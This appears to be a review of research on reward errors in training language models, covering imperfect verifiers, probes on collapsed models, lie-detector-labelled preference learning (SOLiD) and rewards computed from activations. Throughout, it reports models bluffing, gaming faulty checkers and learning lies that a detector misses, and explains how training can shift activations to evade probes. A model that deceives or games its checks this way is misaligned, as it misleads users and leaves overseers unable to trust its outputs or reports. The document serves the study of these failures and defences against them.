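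At 1.25 times the threshold, where pr/b is 0.94, the model still answered 94% of problems. Answering increases the expected reward at this penalty only if accuracy is above 75%, and the model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed that level within 40 steps. This resembles the recoveries in the logic task, although there was no lottery run to confirm the cause.

### What a probe found after collapse

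Ten collapsed models called at least 99% of underivable goals derivable, but their activations still carried the information needed to answer correctly. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this by fitting a linear probe to the two-level logic model's activations before reinforcement learning, then applying the frozen probe to the collapsed models. The probe still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99.

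The scores for underivable goals had moved so far that the probe, at its original threshold, classified 55–98% of them as derivable. A developer who monitored only its yes-or-no verdicts would have missed many of the bluffs. The training reward didn't use the probe, so the shift in scores was a side effect of learning to bluff.

The result fits the definition of a lie better than that of an honest mistake, but it doesn't prove that the model is lying. A probe can find information that the model no longer uses when it answers, and the shift in scores might mean that the model now represents underivable goals as more similar to derivable ones.

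### Why random errors often do little harm

In these experiments, the reward accepted every bluff by design. Most checkers make mistakes less often, and some of their mistakes are close to random. If a checker's TPR and FPR stay fixed, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FPR and a wrong one earns 1 − TPR. The difference is

J = TPR − FPR

A detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% passes 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The gap, J, is 0.4 instead of the 1 a perfect detector would give, so learning is slower but goes in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this result for a simplified model of training, in which wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when J is negative. Work on verifiers often uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, the opposite of the usage here, but J is the same under both definitions.

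Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training Qwen3 8B on MBPP programs and inverting some of the test results. When they inverted the results for a whole group of answers at once, the average score of 89.0% fell by less than 1 percentage point at error rates up to 20%, and by 2.0 points at 30%. These drops are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at the 20% rate allows a loss of 2.9 points. Inverting a whole group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in that group, so at a 30% rate the average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its normal value and keeps the correct sign.

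Errors in single test results did more harm than errors that affected all the tests for one answer, probably because they scrambled the ranking within a group. The final score was 88.4% without errors. At an error rate of 10%, it was 86.3% when the errors affected all the tests for one answer and 85.2% when they affected single tests.

Random errors can do serious harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes one in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted, although J was still 0.4. In another, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. A KL penalty and a limited number of training steps can also turn slower learning into a lower final score.

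### Errors that the model can learn to use

J stays fixed only if the checker's mistakes don't depend on how the model writes. Suppose a checker's only mistake is to pass wrong answers that have a certain feature, and 1% of wrong answers have it at the start. The TPR is then 99% and J is 0.99. If training puts the feature in every answer, the checker passes them all, and both the TPR and J fall to 0. Random errors can't cause this, because no change in the model's behavior makes them more frequent.

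Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to an otherwise exact checker of arithmetic answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the effect depended heavily on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another.

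Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the behavior that accompanied each word. They define a word's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under the exact checker, of the answers that contain it. Rewarding a word that tends to appear in good answers makes the model improve for a while and then stall. Rewarding a word that is common at the start and tends to appear in bad answers can destroy the skill. A rare word that appears in bad answers usually disappears before training can reinforce it.

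The initial error rate poorly predicted how much a checker harmed training. When a checker accepted answers within a fixed distance of the right number, on either side, accuracy stalled. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side, the checker passed fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, especially for one of the two models. A checker that rejected every answer in English started with an FPR close to 100%, yet the models changed how they wrote and then learned the arithmetic.

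Using the exact checker for one step in every ten mostly prevented the stalls. Preventing the collapse required using it for one step in every two, and in most cases the model kept using the rewarded word alongside correct reasoning.

Different kinds of checker tend to make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving it a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving it a J of about 0.50. Random errors at that rate would mostly slow learning, but a judge's errors are not all random. In training on mathematics with one judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed.

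### Leaky test suites

Real test suites make errors that are systematic but not easy to exploit. A wrong program that passes a weak set of tests passes it every time, so the error doesn't average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the harm by training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with two different rewards, using main analyses fixed in advance. One reward used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task. Each reward had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

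During training, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests would have. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, and the upper bound on the harm was 0.75 points. Part of the gap in reward arose because the extra tests sometimes rejected acceptable programs. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests found that 47.6% were wrong (interval 36–61%).

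The model does not appear to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat throughout training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that the reward selected errors the model was already making. A bug that passes the tests for one task is also little help on another, unlike a word that works on every question.

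The small harm in this setting doesn't show that weak tests are safe for larger models or longer training. Weak tests are easy to find in advance, though. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Comparing the reward with the truth

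In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. Because the policy had only 124,416 possible inputs, a program could compute exactly which features mattered. The starting model had a true score of 0.731.

The next table compares several checkers. "Pairs ranked wrongly" is how often a checker scored the worse of two explanations higher in an audit before training, with ties counted as half. The scores are averages where there were two runs.

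| Checker used as the reward | Pairs ranked wrongly | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.87 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| Checks that the cited features are sufficient | 21% | 0.65 |
| Checks that no important feature is missing | 13% | 0.69 |
| Exact, with a 15% error rate on each feature | 14% | 0.66 |

The sufficiency checker gave one trained model a score of 0.940 on new policies, although the model's true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features than the decision depended on, which this checker did not penalize. The checker that looked only at the decision was no better than chance at separating good explanations from bad ones, but it did less damage. Nearly every answer already stated the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal in 137 of 150 steps and the model learned almost nothing. The random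 errors were harmful because those on ten features affected about 80% of the answers.

A checker's average score can be wrong without doing harm, as long as it ranks answers well. A language model used as a judge ranked 9% of pairs wrongly and tended to score explanations slightly too low. Training on its scores gave a true score of 0.865, about the same as training on the exact score. For a given amount of wrong ranking, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. They also did more damage in a second set of experiments, but the amount changed. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score by about 0.22 in the original setup and by 0.02 to 0.10 in the repeats. A developer can use an audit of a checker's ranking errors and bias to reject a risky checker, but not to predict how much harm it would do.

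### Why the training record is not enough

Outside such artificial tasks, a developer usually sees only the checker's verdicts, which can't show whether the model became more accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that, in general, the rest of the training record can't show this either. Two cases can have the same model, prompts and checker, even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both, training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. No method that uses only that record can tell the cases apart, however large it is, so no such method can guarantee that it will reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

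The probe on the collapsed logic models doesn't contradict the proof, because Bottman and Oblomkov fitted it using correct labels from outside the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also uses outside labels. It audits some of the accepted answers and adds a correction to training that makes the wrong ones less likely and the right ones more likely. In a test on a language model, correctness had been falling while reward rose, and the correction reversed the decline.

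## Using a lie detector to label training data

A developer can correct a faulty checker by auditing some of its verdicts, but audits can be expensive. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy says that closely examining one coding agent's transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars. A lie detector can help by picking out the answers that most need auditing.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this approach, which they called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. The detector influences only the preference labels, but some policies still learned to tell lies it missed.

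### From flagged answers to preferences

The experiments used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 invented conversations that Cundy and Gleave generated with commercial language models. In each conversation, the assistant's instructions list several facts, including one the assistant has a reason to hide. A user then asks a question that touches on that fact, and the dataset includes both a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the lie denies it. Other lies exaggerate or leave out the fact that matters, and all the lies in the dataset are lies against context.

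SOLiD has four steps:

1. Costly reviewers label a small sample of answers as truthful or lying. In the experiments, this was 5% of DolusChat. The developer fits a probe to the model's activations on these answers.
2. The probe scores the answers in the training conversations, which make up 90% of the dataset. The remaining 5% is for testing.
3. Flagged answers go to a costly reviewer, who recognises lies and strongly prefers the truth. The rest go to a cheap labeller, who doesn't recognise lies and tends to prefer them.
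4. The resulting preferences train the policy, either through DPO or through a reward model and GRPO.

Cundy justifies the assumption that cheap labellers prefer deceptive answers by pointing out that these answers have fewer constraints. A deceptive answer can include a claim to have solved a problem that the model can't solve, and a labeller who can't check the claim will prefer that answer to an admission of failure.

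Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with fixed payoffs: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that it flags. A standard formula turns the payoffs into preferences:

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

The labellers therefore prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie to the truth 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give the figure for flagged lies as 5%, which is roughly the formula's result for a flagged lie against a missed one. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who used the same payoffs, give 12%.

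### The average lie and the missed lie

If the detector's TPR is t, the average lie earns

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A lie's expected score is higher than the truth's 1 point only if the detector's true positive rate (TPR) is below one-third. The limit is similar if we count preferences instead of points: lies win more than half of all comparisons only when the TPR is below about 38%. A detector that catches half of all lies would therefore seem to be good enough.

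Giving lies a lower average reward than the truth was not enough to prevent lying in practice. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and found that more than 85% of the policy's answers were lies when the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was below about 0.7. At a TPR of 0.7, the average lie earns a reward of −0.1, far less than the truth.

The calculation is wrong because a policy can tell lies that the detector misses more often than average. GRPO compares answers to the same question (eight in these experiments), so it can give missed lies and flagged lies different advantages. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight answers, assuming that the reward model reproduces the payoffs exactly.

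| Group of eight answers | Truthful answer | Missed lie | Flagged lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 truthful, 1 missed lie, 3 flagged lies | +0.56 | +1.46 | −1.24 |
| 7 truthful, 1 missed lie | −0.38 | +2.65 | – |

In the first group, lies earn −0.25 on average, but training most strongly reinforces the lie the detector missed. It also reinforces the truthful answers, because the flagged lies pull the group's average reward below theirs. Once the flagged lies have disappeared, as in the second group, truthful answers earn less than the average and training makes them less likely.

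The payoffs alone favor lies that the detector misses at any TPR below 100%, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that SOLiD does not remove this incentive. The honest results at high TPRs are therefore harder to explain than the dishonest ones. With a TPR of 95%, 8% of the GRPO policy's answers were lies, compared with about 22% for the original model.

### What the reward model can learn

Before GRPO can favor missed lies, the reward model must learn from the preference data which lies the detector misses. If it estimates that a lie has probability q of being missed, the lie's expected payoff is 3q − 1, which exceeds 1 only if q is above two-thirds. For the average lie, q is 1 − t, so the reward model needs evidence that a particular lie is more likely than average to be missed.

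By Bayes' rule, a lie with some feature scores higher than the truth only if the feature is more than 2t/(1 − t) times as common among missed lies as among flagged ones.

| Detector's TPR | Missed lies in 58,500 training conversations | How many times as common the feature must be |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 25,155 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 17,550 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 5,850 | 18 |
| 95% | 2,925 | 38 |
| 99% | 585 | 198 |

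A higher true positive rate (TPR) makes evasion harder because the reward model needs a more distinctive feature and has fewer examples to learn it from.

An experiment with a stronger reward model supports this account. The ordinary reward model learned from the labellers' noisy preferences. Cundy and Gleave replaced it with one that learned the payoffs directly, as a stand-in for a more capable model. GRPO then needed a TPR above about 75% to produce mostly honest policies, compared with about 60% in the same comparison for the ordinary reward model. (The figure of 0.7 is their overall summary, so the threshold is approximate.)

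The stronger reward model recognised about 70% of missed lies at a TPR of 60%, about 35% at 88%, and almost none near 100%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this fully explains the policy's lie rate, because as the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the lie rate jumped from about 25% to 90%. But the lie rate need not rise in proportion to that share. If a small improvement in the reward model moves its score for one kind of lie from just below the truth's score to just above it, GRPO will reinforce that kind of lie until it dominates.

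### The KL penalty

The KL penalty had a much larger effect when the detector caught fewer lies. At a TPR of about 70%, policies trained with a penalty coefficient β below 0.05 gave undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, and raising β steadily reduced the lie rate. At a TPR of about 90%, changing β had much less effect.

The formula for the ideal solution to KL-penalised training shows how much protection to expect. Suppose the reference model lies in 20% of its answers, the detector misses 30% of those lies, and the reward model predicts exactly which lies will be missed. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.5, a model that reached the ideal solution would lie in 36% of its answers. With β at 0.1, the default in these experiments, it would lie in more than 99%, because each missed lie becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to the truth.

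Even if the detector missed only 5% of lies, the ideal solution at β = 0.1 would still lie more than 99% of the time, so the penalty alone can't explain why the policy trained at a TPR of 95% was honest. Cundy and Gleave reach a similar conclusion about their results at a TPR of 90%, attributing the honesty to a reward model that failed to learn from the few missed lies. A developer with a better reward model could lose that protection without changing the detector or the penalty.

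Very low values of β also made the writing worse. At 0.001, every answer followed the same template, which a developer would notice. Answers were varied and fluent at the default of 0.1, so readable text did not show that the policy was honest.

### DPO learned less about the detector

DPO produced far fewer lies from the same preference data. The table gives results for three policies, each tested on 100 questions.

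| Training | Detector's TPR | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With DPO, the lie rate rose gradually as the TPR fell, but it stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs. The KL penalty had little effect on the lie rate. At a TPR of about 90%, it stayed under 10% even when β was very low.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. DPO trains on one fixed truthful answer and one fixed lie for each question, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes a missed lie from a flagged one. It can still learn how often labellers prefer lies. If a policy lied exactly as often as labellers preferred lies, its rate of lying would rise in a straight line from 12% with a perfect detector to 73% with a useless one. The DPO results were much closer to that line than the GRPO results were.

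The same limitation makes DPO less attractive for other purposes, because methods that sample new answers usually train better models. DolusChat has no measure of answer quality, so these experiments can't show how much usefulness a developer would give up by choosing DPO.

### A lower threshold still caught many evasive lies

The policy trained at a TPR of 57% learned to keep almost all its lies below the detector score that had triggered a review during labelling. Many of those lies still scored much higher than truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the same detector could have caught them with a lower threshold, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

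A likely reason is that a lie just below the threshold earns the same 2 points as one far below it, so training gives the policy little incentive to lower the score further. Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed logic models showed a similar pattern, in which a frozen probe still ranked answers well even though its yes-or-no classifications had become unreliable.

Lowering the threshold works best when most answers are lies. The DPO policy's answers also had raised scores, but 85% of the answers were truthful, so a lower threshold would have produced many false alarms. A developer would also need a reason to suspect the policy, which is why Cundy and Gleave recommend a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

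### How many reviews the detector saves

SOLiD reduced human review in the main experiment by less than its purpose suggests. DolusChat's training data contains about 120,000 answers, half of them lies. If the detector flags 80% of lies and 1% of truthful answers, reviewers would label about 6,000 answers to find 3,000 lies for fitting the probe, and then examine 48,600 flagged answers. That comes to 54,600 reviews, or about 45% of the number of answers.

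Random checks would have cost less. If reviewers examine a randomly chosen share s of the answers, a lie earns 2 − 3s on average, which is less than a truthful answer earns once s exceeds one-third. The policy can't avoid this by choosing its lies carefully, because every answer is equally likely to be reviewed. The one-third threshold therefore holds for random checks, although it failed for the detector.

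The detector has an advantage over random checks when lies are rare. Cundy and Gleave consider a case where 10% of answers are lies and the developer accepts a cruder probe, fitted with only 300 known lies, that has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. They calculate that SOLiD would then need 18,000 reviews, including 3,000 to find the lies for the probe. The same number of random checks would cover 15% of the answers, and the average lie would earn 1.55 points, more than the truth earns. (The paper gives 1.475, which doesn't match its formula but leads to the same conclusion.) With SOLiD, the average lie would earn −0.4 points if the policy didn't learn which lies the probe misses. Under GRPO, the policy did learn this at a TPR not far below 80%.

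SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged answer −1 without checking whether it is a lie. This saves all 48,600 reviews in the main experiment, but false positives now put errors into the training data. For example, if the detector flags both answers in a pair, the label is random.

In the 2025 experiments, SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest policies at TPRs of 80–90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where the detector flagged more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model learned more about the detector from these wrongly flagged truths. The increase depended heavily on one policy trained at a TPR of 95%, so it may have been due to chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce the increase. In their runs, both versions of SOLiD ended with roughly 10–20% undetected lies at TPRs of 90% and above. The two versions also gave similar results when a probe fitted to different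 data wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers.

### Larger models

A larger model could make SOLiD work better or worse. Its activations tend to separate lies from truth more clearly, which improves the probe. But a larger model also makes a better reward model, which can learn more about the probe's mistakes. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, because the results varied too much from run to run.

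The scaling study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, published in June 2026, covered Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. At a detector TPR of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The downward trend was statistically robust for Llama at TPRs of 80% and above, and for Qwen at 90% and 99%. At lower TPRs it was weak or absent.

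This is compatible with the 2025 result. The new study covered a 405-fold range of Llama sizes, compared with 8-fold in the earlier study, which makes a gradual trend easier to see. It also adjusted β during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model, since a fixed β lets models of different sizes move by different amounts. The figure for the largest model is uncertain because it comes from one training run and 200 test questions.

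At TPRs up to 80%, larger reward models had a stronger preference for missed lies over the truth, so the trend doesn't mean that they were worse at exploiting the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference models offset this preference by lying less as they got larger, and the KL penalty kept each policy close to its reference model. Across 14 sets of runs, the reward model's preference and the reference model's lie rate both predicted how much the final policy lied, with about equal weight in 12 of the sets.

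Much of the improvement with scale was present before SOLiD began. The smallest original models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, and the largest less than 20%. The small models often made up details that weren't in the conversation, and the judge counted such answers as deceptive, so some of their supposedly deceptive answers were probably hallucinations rather than lies. The fall from 34% to 14% is good evidence that SOLiD keeps working as models grow, but weaker evidence that it becomes more effective.

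### How the two studies counted lies

Both studies used GPT-4o to decide which answers were lies, but with different instructions. In the 2025 study, it chose between "truthful" and "deceptive", and its labels matched human labels on 91 of 100 answers. In the 2026 study, it could also answer "ambiguous", and it was explicitly told to count omitting important details as deception.

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied both judges to the same 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy trained at a TPR of 70%. The older judge called 57.5% of them lies and the newer one 74%. A person who labelled the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the newer judge on 28. The judges differed less on the original model, where the older one called 23.5% of answers lies and the newer one 30%. The older judge was therefore least reliable on policies trained under pressure to deceive,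 which often misled by leaving things out. The lie rates from 2025 are probably too low for those policies.

Even with the stricter judge, lying rose less steeply as the TPR fell than it had in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the likely causes are the different handling of the KL penalty and the shorter training of the reward model. But their test with a fixed β produced nearly the same rates of undetected lies, so the reward model is the more plausible explanation. They trained it for two passes through the data instead of four, so it may have learned less about the detector's mistakes.

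They also refitted the probe on the trained policies' activations, and the rate of undetected lies hardly changed. So the probe did not miss lies simply because the model had changed since the probe was first fitted. This is expected when the detector affects only the labels, because training does not reward the policy for altering its activations.

### When the detector's data doesn't match

A developer may have no labelled lies for the task at hand and have to fit the probe to another dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with MASK and with TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple factual statements. After training, the rates of undetected lies were close to those with a probe fitted to DolusChat, but the probes from other datasets flagged many more truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false positive rates at a TPR of 90%:

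| Probe fitted to | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The training data contains about 55,000 truthful answers. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector sends roughly 165 of them to the costly reviewers. At a rate of 67%, it sends about 37,000 and no longer saves much money.

Similar problems arose within DolusChat when a probe fitted to the dataset's prewritten answers was applied to answers the model had generated itself. For the 8-billion-parameter model at high true positive rates, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers as lies. Fitting it to the model's own answers mostly solved this. But Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on models' own lies and found that the detectors still generalized poorly to new kinds of cases, where they barely outperformed models that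 were only prompted to look for lies.

A more serious mismatch concerns spontaneous lies, which the models told without being instructed to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually gave the models that instruction, but a few lies appeared without it. In the test data, 271 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 2,979 lies and 122 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 2,928 were spontaneous. The probe separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at the threshold in use it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

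If the TPR were that low during training, the average lie would earn 1.73 or 1.94 points, so a policy would gain by lying even if it couldn't tell missed lies from flagged ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the probe is broken. The spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some of the labels are debatable. Still, a TPR of 99% on written or instructed lies is little evidence of the TPR on lies a model would tell on its own, and SOLiD's result depends on the TPR for those spontaneous lies.

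### Visible lies and simulated labellers

Lies in DolusChat are unusually easy to find because the conversation always contains the fact that exposes them. A judge model can spot the lie by reading the conversation, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it to outperform a probe here. Probes would be most valuable where the text doesn't reveal the lie, but neither study tested such a case.

The labellers are also simpler than real ones because they follow a fixed rule and only compare truthful answers with lies. Ordinary preference data contains many pairs in which both answers are honest and one is more helpful, and developers need cheap labellers for these pairs. Adding them could change how quickly a reward model learns to favor lies the detector misses, but the experiments don't show whether it would learn this faster or slower.

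Neither study trained reasoning models. A long chain of reasoning gives a monitor more text to read, but Hollinsworth and colleagues note that it may also make deception harder to detect. They add that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of training as developers rely more on rewards from verifiers, which involve no labelling step for SOLiD to improve.

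## Rewarding a model by reading its internal activations

In SOLiD, the probe only decides which answers go to a reviewer. A developer can also train a model directly on the probe's score. Each reward then takes very little compute, but no reviewer corrects the probe's mistakes. In the experiments so far, one model hallucinated much less, while another lost more than half its accuracy as its probe score rose to 0.99 out of 1.

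### What activations can add to a judge of text

A judge that reads only text has to rely on its own knowledge or look the claim up. A probe can use whatever the trained model represents about the claim, which may be more than the model's output shows. Goodfire's announcement of *Features as Rewards* suggests several reasons a model might state a falsehood that its activations mark as doubtful. The model may not treat a question as a request for facts, because models also write fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident invention. The parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that produce the claim.

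*Features as Rewards* tested whether activations carry this extra information. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, wrote 256 responses to each of its own hallucinations. The paper compared selecting a response by probe score with selecting one by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. It reports that the probes' selections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. However, the comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model that also judged which responses succeeded.

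A probe is less useful when the fault is visible in the text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* describes DPO training on pairs of answers ranked by either a probe or a text classifier. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14% with the probe and to 11% with the text classifier. The same classifier graded the results, which favored the model trained with it. The difference could also be due to chance, since the comparison used one training run and 100 test prompts.

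### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, another Goodfire paper, separated what training against a probe does into two effects. Let C(y) be the cost that the probe gives to an output y, so that an output it reads as false has a high cost. The policy produces y with probability π(y), and its expected cost is the sum of π(y)C(y) over all possible outputs. Both factors can depend on the policy's weights. By the product rule, the gradient of the expected cost is

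E[C(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇C(y)]

Here E is an average over the outputs the policy samples, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The first term changes which outputs the policy produces. The second changes how the policy represents a given output. In the full formula, C(y) adds up costs over the whole output:

C(y) = Σ γ^(t−1) ρ(z_t)

The probe's score at the t-th word or word fragment is z_t. The function ρ turns this score into a penalty, and γ makes later penalties count less.

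Suppose the policy answers a question truthfully 60% of the time and lies 40%. The probe assigns a penalty of 0.1 to the truthful answer and 0.9 to the lie, so the expected penalty is 0.42. If the policy becomes more honest and lies only 20% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.26. It also falls to 0.26 if the policy still lies 40% of the time but represents the lie differently, so that the lie's penalty drops to 0.5.

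A developer can remove the second term by using the probe's score only as a reward, a fixed number through which no gradients pass. The policy's weights still change at each step, so its activations may drift away from those the probe was trained on. The developer can avoid this problem too by running the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the probe to the copy's activations, which depend only on the text.

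Neither change makes the first term safe, because that term favors any output with a low penalty, including a falsehood that the probe misses. Using a frozen copy also loses part of the advantage of reading activations. The copy's activations can represent that a written claim is false, but they can't reveal something the policy represents internally if it leaves no trace in the text.

The remaining choice is whether to refit the probe. In the example, if the penalty for the lie fell to 0.5 because the activations had moved, refitting could bring it back to about 0.9. Moving the activations would then reduce the penalty only temporarily, unless they moved in a way that the probe's labelled examples didn't cover. Refitting matters most when the probe reads the policy itself, because a frozen copy's activations for a given text never change.

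### Early work on sycophancy

An early version of the idea dealt with sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user too readily, even about false statements. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a probe to the activations of a reward model. They subtracted the probe's score S from the ordinary reward R:

adjusted reward = R − λS

Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the ordinary reward across answers to the same prompt. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one, and selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less under the adjusted reward. However, they never trained the model that wrote the answers,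 so it could not adapt to the probe.

Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy in a real training run. They asked OLMo 3, an open model, factual multiple-choice questions and then told it its answer was wrong. Preference training had made the model change its answer more often, although a judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Removing suspicious examples or penalizing them in the reward did little better than training the model less.

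A different penalty worked. Let s be the margin by which the model prefers the better answer in a training pair, z its activations, and v the direction in the activations that corresponds to sycophancy. The penalty is the square of

(∇s · v)(z · v)

where ∇s is the gradient of the margin with respect to the activations. The second factor measures how strongly the sycophancy feature is present, and the first measures how much the margin responds to it. Their product estimates how much the feature contributes to the model's preference. The model can therefore go on representing sycophancy as long as its preferences don't depend on it. This kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving most of what the model gained from preference training, and it worked on models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

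### How Features as Rewards trained a model to correct itself

*Features as Rewards* applied probes to falsehoods in long answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Gemma-3-12B answers questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as history, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the checkable claims and uses web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated.
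2. The developer fits two probes to these labels. One finds claims in the text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy receives a separate prompt about it. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. Two more probes score the response. One learned from Gemini's labels to recognise good retractions, and the other to recognise good corrections. Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.
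5. Reinforcement learning uses the score as part of the reward, for 360 steps in the main experiment.

The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. An unreadable response therefore gets almost no reward, even if its probe score is high. Good retractions are easier to learn than good corrections, since a correction must also give the right fact. To stop the policy from only retracting, the researchers adjusted the reward to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

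In one published example, the model credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles. It then inserted a correction giving the number as seven.

### Where the 58% reduction came from

The headline figure describes a complete system, in which the probes keep running after training and the model's corrections go into the text as it writes. Suppose the original Gemma would have produced 1,000 hallucinations. The reduction of about 580 has these parts:

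| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations avoided |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 100 |
| Corrections in the text make later claims more accurate | 350 |
| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged claims themselves | 130 |
| Total | 580 |

Training accounts for less than half of the total reduction in hallucinations. The original Gemma, with the same probes running and its own corrections placed in the text, produced about 31% fewer hallucinations. A correction in the text seems to make the model hallucinate less in the rest of its answer, whether or not it has been trained to write good corrections. Training and selection among 32 candidate responses added the other 27 percentage points, and the paper reports that selection made only a slight difference.

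A developer who plans to switch the probes off after training should expect the 10% reduction in the first row of the table. The reward depended only on the policy's responses to flagged claims, not on the claims in its original answers, so even this reduction was a side effect.

The net gain from direct fixes is smaller than the number of successful fixes. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model fixed 22% of these and properly retracted another 36%, so it dealt with about a third of all its hallucinations. At that rate, it would deal with nearly 180 of the 550 that remain after the first two effects, but the net gain was 130. New errors probably explain the difference. About 15% of the flagged claims were true, and a model that tries to correct a true claim may replace it with a false one.

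Making fewer claims explains little of the model's improvement. Without inserted corrections, its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original Gemma. With corrections in the text, the average fell to 59.1. If the missing claims would have been as accurate as the rest, this drop accounts for about 7 of the 58 points. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests changed little, with the largest loss on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. Many corrections in one answer could still push the model into degenerate text, though the paper describes this as rare.

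Computing the probes' rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. *Features as Rewards* estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. These figures are rough, since the version of the paper on Goodfire's website puts the entire 360-step run at about $2,500. They also appear to leave out the cost of using Gemini to label the probes' training data.

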